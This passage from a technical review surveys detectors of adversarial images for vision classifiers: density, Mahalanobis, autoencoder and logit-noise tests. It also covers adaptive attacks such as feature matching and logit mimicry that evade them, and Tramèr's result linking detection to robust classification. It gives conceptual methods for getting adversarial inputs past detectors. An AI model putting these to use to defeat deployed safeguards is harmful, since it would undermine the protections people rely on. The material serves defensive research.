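In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defence using its public code. With the same limit of 8 grey levels, they reduced accuracy on attacked images from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures are corrected, because the first version of the re-evaluation had a bug, discovered by Fort, that allowed perturbations far above the limit.

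AutoAttack had failed mainly because CrossMax and the random noise made the gradients hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues built their adversarial images against a version that averaged the layers' logits instead, and most of these images also fooled the real defence. So a single small perturbation can mislead enough layers at once to change their combined answer. The re-evaluation doesn't contradict the finding that an attack on the final answer leaves earlier layers mostly intact, because it didn't test such attacks layer by layer.

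### Detectors that read the feature vector

A detector can also ask whether an image's activations are unusual for its predicted class. The last hidden layer is a natural place to look, because the logits are weighted sums of its activations. A common method is *kernel density estimation*, which scores an image by how many training images of the predicted class have similar feature vectors. With Gaussian weights, the score is

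$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training images of that class and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of each one fades with distance. A low density is suspicious. With $\sigma = 2$ and three training images at distances of 1, 2 and 2, the density is 0.50. At distances of 5, 5 and 6, it is only 0.001.

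*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) credits this detector to Feinman and colleagues and explains why it might succeed where softmax confidence fails. High confidence suggests a correct prediction on images like the training data, because the network was usually right about such images. Far from the training data, the network is extrapolating, and an attacker can search for points where it happens to be confident. A density score directly measures whether an image lies far from the training data.

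Pang and colleagues also changed how the classifier is trained so that density would separate the images better. Their loss, *reverse cross-entropy*, encourages high confidence in the correct class and equal probabilities for the others. They measure how equal these other probabilities are by rescaling them to add up to 1 and computing the entropy. For probabilities of (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), this entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two remaining classes. For (0.94, 0.059, 0.001), the softmax confidence is still 0.94, but the entropy is 0.08.

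They prove a result that explains the purpose of this loss. Suppose all the wrong classes are tied, and an attacker must keep this entropy unchanged. The wrong classes then stay tied as the correct class loses its lead, so it becomes tied with all of them at once. With ten classes, the nearest adversarial image therefore has a softmax confidence of 10%. To raise the confidence, the attacker must move the image further, or break the tie and change the entropy. The entropy can be computed from accurate probabilities, without logits or hidden features.

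Another way to measure unusual features is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It summarises the natural images of class $c$ by their mean feature vector $\mu_c$, and the spread of the features around these means by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$M_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\!\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This squared distance gives more weight to directions in which natural images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a shift of 4 gives a score of 16 in the first but 0.64 in the second. An engineer can compute this score at any layer and combine the results. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) write in *AEGIS* that this method often works less well on deeper networks and complex, high-dimensional data.

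Their own detector uses hidden layers differently. It makes ten altered copies of an image and measures how similar the copies' activations are to their average in one early layer and one middle layer. The final classifier combines these two measures with three others, so the detector's average AUROC of 91.8% over five attacks doesn't show how much the hidden layers contribute.

In principle, the feature vector contains all the information in the logits, and more. Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit network had 128 features and ten logits, so the features can move in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit. An attack that targets only the logits isn't designed to keep the features normal in those directions. But a detector needs more data to learn what is normal in 128 dimensions than in ten.

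There is little direct evidence on whether hidden-layer features or logits work better for detection in practice. Osakabe and colleagues compared their logit detector with Lee and colleagues' hidden-layer detector, but the logit detector also used a second classifier, so the result is weak evidence about which input is better. A fairer test would train one detector on the features and another on the logits of the same network.

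Distances in other layers can be informative too. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress and rebuild a layer's activations on natural images. A large rebuilding error marks the activations as unusual. In most of the tested combinations of network, dataset, layer and attack, the error rose clearly as the perturbation grew to twice its normal limit, so a stronger attack may mislead the classifier more but also be easier to detect.

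### Making the hidden layers match another image

An attacker can avoid unusual activations by copying those of a real image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack of this kind by Sabour and colleagues from 2015. The attacker picks a source image $x$, a target image $x_t$ of another class and a layer $l$, and then solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\| \quad \text{with} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

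where $f_l$ gives the activations of layer $l$. The result still looks like the source image, but its activations in that layer resemble those of the target image. Sabour and colleagues checked this by reconstructing pictures from the activations of the attacked images, and the reconstructions resembled the target images.

This is direct evidence against the general claim that adversarial noise doesn't fool internal representations. If the match at layer $l$ were exact, every later layer, including the logits, would also be identical to the target image's, because the network computes them from layer $l$ alone. No probe, density score or logit detector could then distinguish the attacked image from an ordinary member of the target class unless it used layers before $l$. Real matches are approximate, so some detection may still be possible at layer $l$ or later. Matching a deeper layer leaves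 the attacker with fewer later activations to control, but more earlier ones go unmatched.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that, for ordinary networks, it is easy to make pairs of images that have similar feature vectors in the last hidden layer but can look completely different to a person. One samples two images and changes the first to bring its feature vector closer to the second's. A feature vector that seems typical of a class therefore doesn't guarantee that the image shows that class.

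### Does detection get harder with depth?

In *split inference*, a phone or sensor runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the activations can change them without altering the image. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) studied how well the server can detect such changes at different split points.

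The attack compresses the transmitted activations into a short code, moves the code towards one that leads to another answer, and rebuilds the activations from the result. The attack's strength sets how far the code moves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The detector uses its own autoencoder, trained on natural activations, and measures how badly the received ones fit. It also allows for noise on the wireless link, which can make harmless activations look unusual.

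The table gives the AUROC at an attack strength of 0.8 and severe link noise, with the split layer in brackets.

| Network | Earliest split | | | Latest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% (12) | 100% (16) | 99.4% (18) | 55.5% (20) |
| AlexNet | 95.3% (3) | 76.8% (6) | 91.8% (8) | 56.7% (10) |
| MobileNet | 81.9% (20) | 98.1% (40) | – | 92.6% (50) |

For VGG-19 and AlexNet, detection was close to chance at the latest split. Yousefi and Debroy explain that forged activations in deeper layers resemble natural ones more closely and lead to more confident errors. At a strength of 0.4, for example, VGG-19's average confidence was 39% after an attack at layer 12 and 96% after one at layer 20. MobileNet doesn't follow this pattern, since its worst result came at the earliest split. The drop at VGG-19's layer 20 also depends on the attack strength and the noise. The AUROC there was 85.3%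 at a strength of 0.6 and 81.5% with milder noise.

Part of the difference may come from how well the attacker can rebuild the activations. At a strength of 0, the attack only compresses and rebuilds them, yet it had a success rate of 76.9% at VGG-19's layer 12. The rebuilt activations must have been poor copies, which would make them easy to detect at any strength. An attack on pixels doesn't have this problem, because the network computes every activation. So the study shows how detection of forged activations varies with the layer, but not where an ordinary adversarial image is easiest to detect.

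### A direction that had to be added

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pixel attacks in a middle layer of CLIP. They measured the layer's response along one output direction for 1,000 natural and 1,000 attacked images, and the two sets of responses overlapped substantially. After they edited the layer's weights, the responses to natural images stayed near zero, but those to attacked images were much larger.

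The overlap before the edit might suggest that the layer had been fooled, but the edit itself shows otherwise. Write $h(x)$ for the input of the edited weight matrix $W$, $\hat{y}$ for the output direction and $\hat{t}$ for an input direction that attacks tend to shift. The response after the edit is

$$p(x) = \hat{y} \cdot W h(x) + 8\, \hat{t} \cdot h(x)$$

with Wang and colleagues' settings. The first term is the original response. The second is new, but it depends only on $h(x)$, which the edit doesn't change. The sign of the attack was therefore already in the layer's input, and a detector could have read $\hat{t} \cdot h(x)$ from the unedited network. There was also little reason to expect a signal along $\hat{y}$, since Wang and colleagues had derived that direction from an unrelated text prompt, such as "a white teapot".

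To find $\hat{t}$, they averaged the shift that PGD caused in the activations for 1,000 ImageNet images. They kept only the directions in which natural activations are weak, and gave more weight to the weakest of these, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. The average is useful only if attacked images of different classes shift in a similar way. If they do, many small shifts in a known pattern add up to a clear signal, as in the earlier example.

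Wang and colleagues used the detector to decide which images to repair, and accuracy on attacked images was highest when they placed it in layer 6. Earlier and later layers did considerably worse. This may be because activations in early layers have changed too little, while those in late layers already resemble another class. But the accuracy depends on both detection and repair, so it can't confirm that explanation.

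### How much noise the logits retain

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about image noise reaches a network's output. They studied three vision-language models, which answer questions about images and compute a logit for every word or word fragment they could produce next. They added Gaussian noise, motion blur or glass blur to computer-generated scenes and asked the models whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to recover the noise's strength and type from the hidden states or from a limited number of logits.

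The table gives the range over the three models. A probe that has learned nothing would have an error of 1.00 for noise strength and an accuracy of 33% for noise type.

| Input to the probe | Error for noise strength | Accuracy for noise type |
|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 100% |
| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.77–0.78 | 37–51% |
| About 10–13 logits (all forms of "yes" and "no") | 0.10–0.39 | 68–83% |
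| About 30–40 logits | 0.08–0.17 | 83–94% |
| About 500–600 logits | 0.02–0.03 | 100% |

The hidden states held nearly all the information about the noise, and several hundred logits were almost as informative. The top two logits gave only a weak signal in Fedzechkina and colleagues' own figures, although they write that even these two predict the noise with high accuracy.

These results support the idea that logits can carry traces of a disturbance that the answer doesn't show, and that a detector works better with many logits. A classifier with 1,000 classes might therefore give a detector more useful information than one with ten. But Fedzechkina and colleagues used ordinary noise and blur, which were often visible and weren't optimised to change the logits. Repeating the experiment with PGD images would show whether a small adversarial perturbation leaves as clear a trace.

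## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

Logit-based detection has mostly failed against attackers who know the detector and can compute everything it computes. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if its designer took the detector into account. Roth and colleagues' noise test flagged about 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attacker didn't know about the test. An independent team later used an adaptive attack to reduce a similar detection rate to about 2%.

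### Why an attacker can make the logits look normal

A network misclassifies an image whenever a wrong class has the largest logit. The other logits, their overall level and their response to noise can all still be normal. Standard attacks leave traces in these features only because their designers had no reason to avoid doing so.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) point out in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that the traces adversarial images leave in the logits are not "tied" to how classification works, since a network can classify well with or without them. An attacker who can compute the logits can therefore alter an image so that it is misclassified and still produces normal-looking logits.

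An attacker can adjust far more values than the detector checks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while a detector that compares the ten logits with and without noise uses only 20 numbers. In a linear network, an attacker could fix all 20 and still have at least 3,052 independent directions in which to change the image. Real networks aren't linear and the change has to stay small, so this count doesn't guarantee success. But every natural image of the wrong class has normal logits, so the network can produce them. The attacker needs an image with such logits that is close enough to the original, and in ordinary networks, small changes to the pixels can change the logits a lot.

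The randomness of the noise gives little protection because the detector averages over many noisy copies, and an attacker can predict that average even though they can't predict a single draw.

Detectors had failed in this way before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use.

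### The noise test's own trial

Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an informed attacker, who looked for perturbations that keep working when noise is added. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results for this attacker and one who didn't know about the detector. The last two columns give the accuracy on the informed attacker's images with and without the correction step, which is meant to restore the original class.

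| Network | Flagged, unaware attacker | Flagged, informed attacker | False alarms, informed trial | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% | 71.4% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% | 75.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 56.6% |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% | 81.3% | 4.1% | 14.5% | 56.5% |

The wide residual network had the highest detection rate against the unaware attacker and the lowest against the informed one. So a high score in the usual kind of test, against an unaware attacker, didn't indicate how well the detector would work against an informed one.

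Roth and colleagues considered the results remarkably good compared with those of an earlier detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and Wagner had reduced that detector's detection rate to 2%. Roth and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about their defence could not evade it. They had tried several informed attacks, including one that worked through the statistical test itself, and reported the most effective. But such trials give only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, because someone may find a better attack.

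### The re-test

Hosseini and colleagues found such an attack within months. They tested a 56-layer residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same limit of 8 grey levels per pixel. Their *logit mimicry* attack produced misclassified images whose logits, with and without noise, resembled those of natural images of the wrong class. The table gives the share of attacked images that the noise test flagged at a false positive rate of 5%.

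| Strength of the detector's noise (grey levels) | Unaware attacker | Attacker who allows for noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 1,275 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column covers the kind of attack that Roth and colleagues had tried themselves, and the noise test still caught about half or more of these images. Against logit mimicry, it did worse than chance, catching fewer than the 5% of attacks that random flagging would catch at this false positive rate. The test therefore flagged mimicry images less often than natural images.

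The noise in the last row is strong enough to turn more than 90% of the pixel values fully dark or fully bright, so the noisy copies of all images must have nearly the same logits. The change in the logits then depends almost entirely on the undisturbed image, so this row doesn't really test sensitivity to noise. The high detection rate for the unaware attacker therefore suggests that this attack had left the logits at unusual values before any noise was added.

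Mimicry also removed the adversarial cone that Roth and colleagues had found around attacked images. The original class was most likely over some range of noise strengths with the usual attack, but never with mimicry. Low resistance to noise is therefore typical of the usual attacks but not a necessary feature of adversarial examples.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence. They replaced the fixed statistical test with a small neural network that takes as input the image's ten logits and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. At a noise strength of 13 grey levels, this raised the detection rate from 48.8% to 93.5% against the attacker who only allowed for noise. Next, they trained the network on mimicry images, then retrained it for 25 rounds, each time on new images made to evade its latest version. After each repair, they adapted the attack again.

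| Detector | False alarms | Flagged before the attack was adapted again | Flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the usual attack | 5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Trained on mimicry images | 5% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 5% | 83.1% | 2.9% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 1% | 49.4% | 0.6% |

The 62.7% shows that the first mimicry images still had recognisable logits. They may have been too typical, since they imitated the average natural image of a class, and real images vary around that average. But learning to recognise one imitation didn't help the detector recognise the next, even after 25 rounds.

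### How far the conclusion reaches

Hosseini and colleagues' experiments are too narrow to support their conclusion that "statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples". They used one network and one dataset, and gave the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. The detector had only two hidden layers of 100 units, and each round of retraining added only 1,000 attacked images. They also tested each noise strength separately, whereas the full noise test takes a vote over several kinds and strengths of noise, so an attacker would have to satisfy more conditions to pass it.

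The failure is still unlikely to be limited to one network. A second group, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, also showed in 2020 that the noise test fails against an attacker with full access. The argument about room for manoeuvre also applies to any network whose logits respond strongly to small changes in the image.

That condition may explain why 25 rounds of retraining achieved so little. Retraining changed how the detector used the logits but not the classifier that produced them. As long as an attacker can move an image's logits almost anywhere within the perturbation limit, the attacker can imitate images of the wrong class. Improving how the detector uses the logits can't prevent this, but making the classifier harder to manipulate might.

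### Robust detection implies robust classification

A classifier with a detector is *robust* on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the original correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any such system can be used to build a classifier that never flags anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

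Suppose the system is robust up to 8 grey levels, and an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog by up to 4. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the system doesn't flag the image, return its answer.
2. If it does, search all images within 4 grey levels of the attacked one for any that the system doesn't flag, and return the answer for that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within 4 grey levels and the system accepts it. That image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 grey levels from the original. The system is robust at that distance and didn't flag the image, so its answer must be "dog". The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

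Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. It doesn't give engineers a practical classifier, because the search is far too slow to run on real networks. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation when they classify an image. Robustness seems to be limited mainly by a shortage of data. Adversarial training, for example, can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 but does much worse on new ones. A detection result that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspicious, even if that classifier would be slow.

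To apply the check, Tramèr subtracts a system's rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. For the seven-layer network in Roth and colleagues' informed trial, this gives 100 − 2.8 − 24.5 − 6.2 = 66.5%. The table compares such figures with those of the best robust classifiers of the time at half the distance.

| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation limit | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
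|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (hidden-layer distances) | CIFAR-10 | 20 grey levels | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10 grey levels | at least 76% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$ of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues (noise test) | CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | at least 66% | 79% |

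Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results of 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. This is mainly because Tramèr treated the results as claims about all attacks, although most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed ones.

The noise test was one of the two that passed the check, yet the mimicry attack defeated it. Passing therefore shows only that a claim isn't implausibly strong. The outcome also depends on which figures are used. The wide residual network's figures for an unaware attacker imply an accuracy of 100 − 0.2 − 0.9 − 3.8 = 95.1%, far above 79%, so anyone who had taken the 99.1% detection rate as a claim about all attackers would have had good reason to doubt it.

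Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector flags an image if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different class. This search is also impractical, and the detector wrongly flags natural images on which the classifier isn't robust. But it uses only the classifier's predicted classes, which follow from its logits. So robust detection from the logits of a robust classifier is possible in principle, and the general conclusion of Hosseini and colleagues is too strong.

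Systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy for a classifier was 39% against perturbations of 4 grey levels and 33% against 8. A guaranteed detector reached 37% at 8 grey levels and 32% at 16. Adding a detector thus roughly doubled the perturbation a system could withstand at similar accuracy, as the theorems suggest, but brought little other benefit.

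### When the verifier itself learns to resist attacks

A recent detector, described in *Learning to Verify*, comes closer to making the classifier harder to manipulate. It uses a second network, the verifier, trained on images made to mislead both the verifier and the classifier. The next table gives its results against attackers who knew about the verifier and attacked both networks, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of natural images. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

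| Dataset | Flagged, $L_\infty$ limit | AUROC, $L_\infty$ limit | Flagged, $L_2$ limit | AUROC, $L_2$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 79.1% | 2.7% | 64.5% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 80.8% | 2.4% | 71.5% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 79.9% | 62.0% | 87.9% |

A detection rate of 38.8% is low, but much higher than the 2.9% that Hosseini and colleagues reached after 25 rounds. Two other attacks with the same $L_\infty$ limit, which the verifier hadn't trained on, gave nearly the same detection rates. The verifier also clearly outperformed detectors based on softmax confidence and on energy when the attacker targeted each one directly. Energy uses all the logits, so this is further evidence against relying on an unprotected classifier's logits. In tests with parts of the method removed, most of the improvement came from training the verifier on attacks aimed at it.

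By Tramèr's calculation, the CIFAR-10 result implies a robust accuracy of about 27%, which is plausible. It also leaves a lot of room for improvement, because a classifier with 79% robust accuracy against perturbations of 4 grey levels would in principle allow a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8 grey levels.

The $L_2$ results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are poor. The AUROC is well above 50%, but at the chosen thresholds the verifier flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of natural ones. The size of the perturbation, rather than its type, may be part of the reason. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7, while the $L_2$ attack had a limit of 3.0. STL-10 images have 96 by 96 pixels, so if the networks received them at full size, the same change would give a distance of about 5.2. The $L_2$ limit would then be stricter than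 the 8-level limit on STL-10, which could explain why detection was better there.

### Attackers with limited access

All these attackers could see inside the classifier and the detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the noise test and eight other defences against attackers who saw only the defended system's final answer, which was either a class or a flag. These attackers had some or all of the training images and could submit images to the system. They trained a substitute network to imitate it, made adversarial images against the substitute, and hoped these images would also work on the real system.

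The table shows the share of attacked images that the system either classified correctly or, with the noise test, flagged. The attack is untargeted MIM, which is BIM with momentum. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Share of training images the attacker has | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise test | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, noise test |
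|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise test helped at every level of access, by 19.3 percentage points on average and by 31.9 against the best-equipped attacker. Only one defence did better there. It combines several networks that each transform the image differently, and flags any image on which they disagree. On Fashion-MNIST, the noise test gained only 2.3 points on average, so limiting the attacker's access doesn't reliably make the test effective.

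The test also reduced accuracy on natural images by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, mostly through false alarms. If a false alarm is as bad as a wrong answer, the 31.9-point gain outweighs the 21-point loss only when at least 40% of images are attacked. Roth and colleagues lost only 0.2 points on natural CIFAR-10 images with their own version, so some of the loss may come from how Mahmood and colleagues rebuilt the test and set its thresholds. Their attacks were also less restricted, with limits of about 13 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 26 for Fashion-MNIST in the 2021 journal version.

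An attacker with limited access can't compute the real logits, and so can't directly optimize an image to make them look normal. Mahmood and colleagues add that a flagged image is of no use for training the attacker's substitute model, because the flag doesn't reveal which class the network would have chosen.

Some attacks fail even without a detector. The undefended CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 98.6% of the Carlini–Wagner images made against the substitute trained on all the training data. An image that only just crosses the substitute's class boundary may well not cross the real network's.

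These results don't cover every attacker without inside access. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely only on repeated queries, because even slight randomness tends to disrupt them. They also didn't test an attacker who knows how the noise test works and builds it into the substitute model. Such an attacker could try to imitate normal logits on the substitute, and nobody seems to have measured how often this would also work against the real model.

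### What a detector can still be good for

A defender can accept all this and still argue that a detector that takes little compute stops attackers who don't know about it. Many experiments have tested this, often with good results. But *GraphRectify* (2026), which describes a way to transfer detectors between networks, notes that attackers can often bypass detectors that seemed reliable in such tests. An unaware attacker may also happen to choose an attack that the detector handles badly. For example, Li and colleagues' corrector, trained on DeepFool, recovered none of the PGD images.

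Another argument is that a detector forces the attacker to alter the image more visibly. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the average $L_2$ distortion more than tripled for a detector based on softmax. The evidence for the noise test is less encouraging. Mimicry succeeded within 8 grey levels, a limit just large enough for ordinary attacks on Roth and colleagues' networks. Hosseini and colleagues don't report the average distortion, so mimicry may still have needed larger changes within that limit. Finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image, with and without the detector, would show how much extra distortion the detector forces.

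A detector might also make more attacks fail by leaving the attacker fewer images to choose from. Hosseini and colleagues' results are evidence against this for logits, since more than 99% of their attacks still fooled the classifier and almost none of the images were flagged. *Learning to Verify* evaluated its verifier only on attacks that had already fooled the classifier, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed because the attacker had to mislead both networks.
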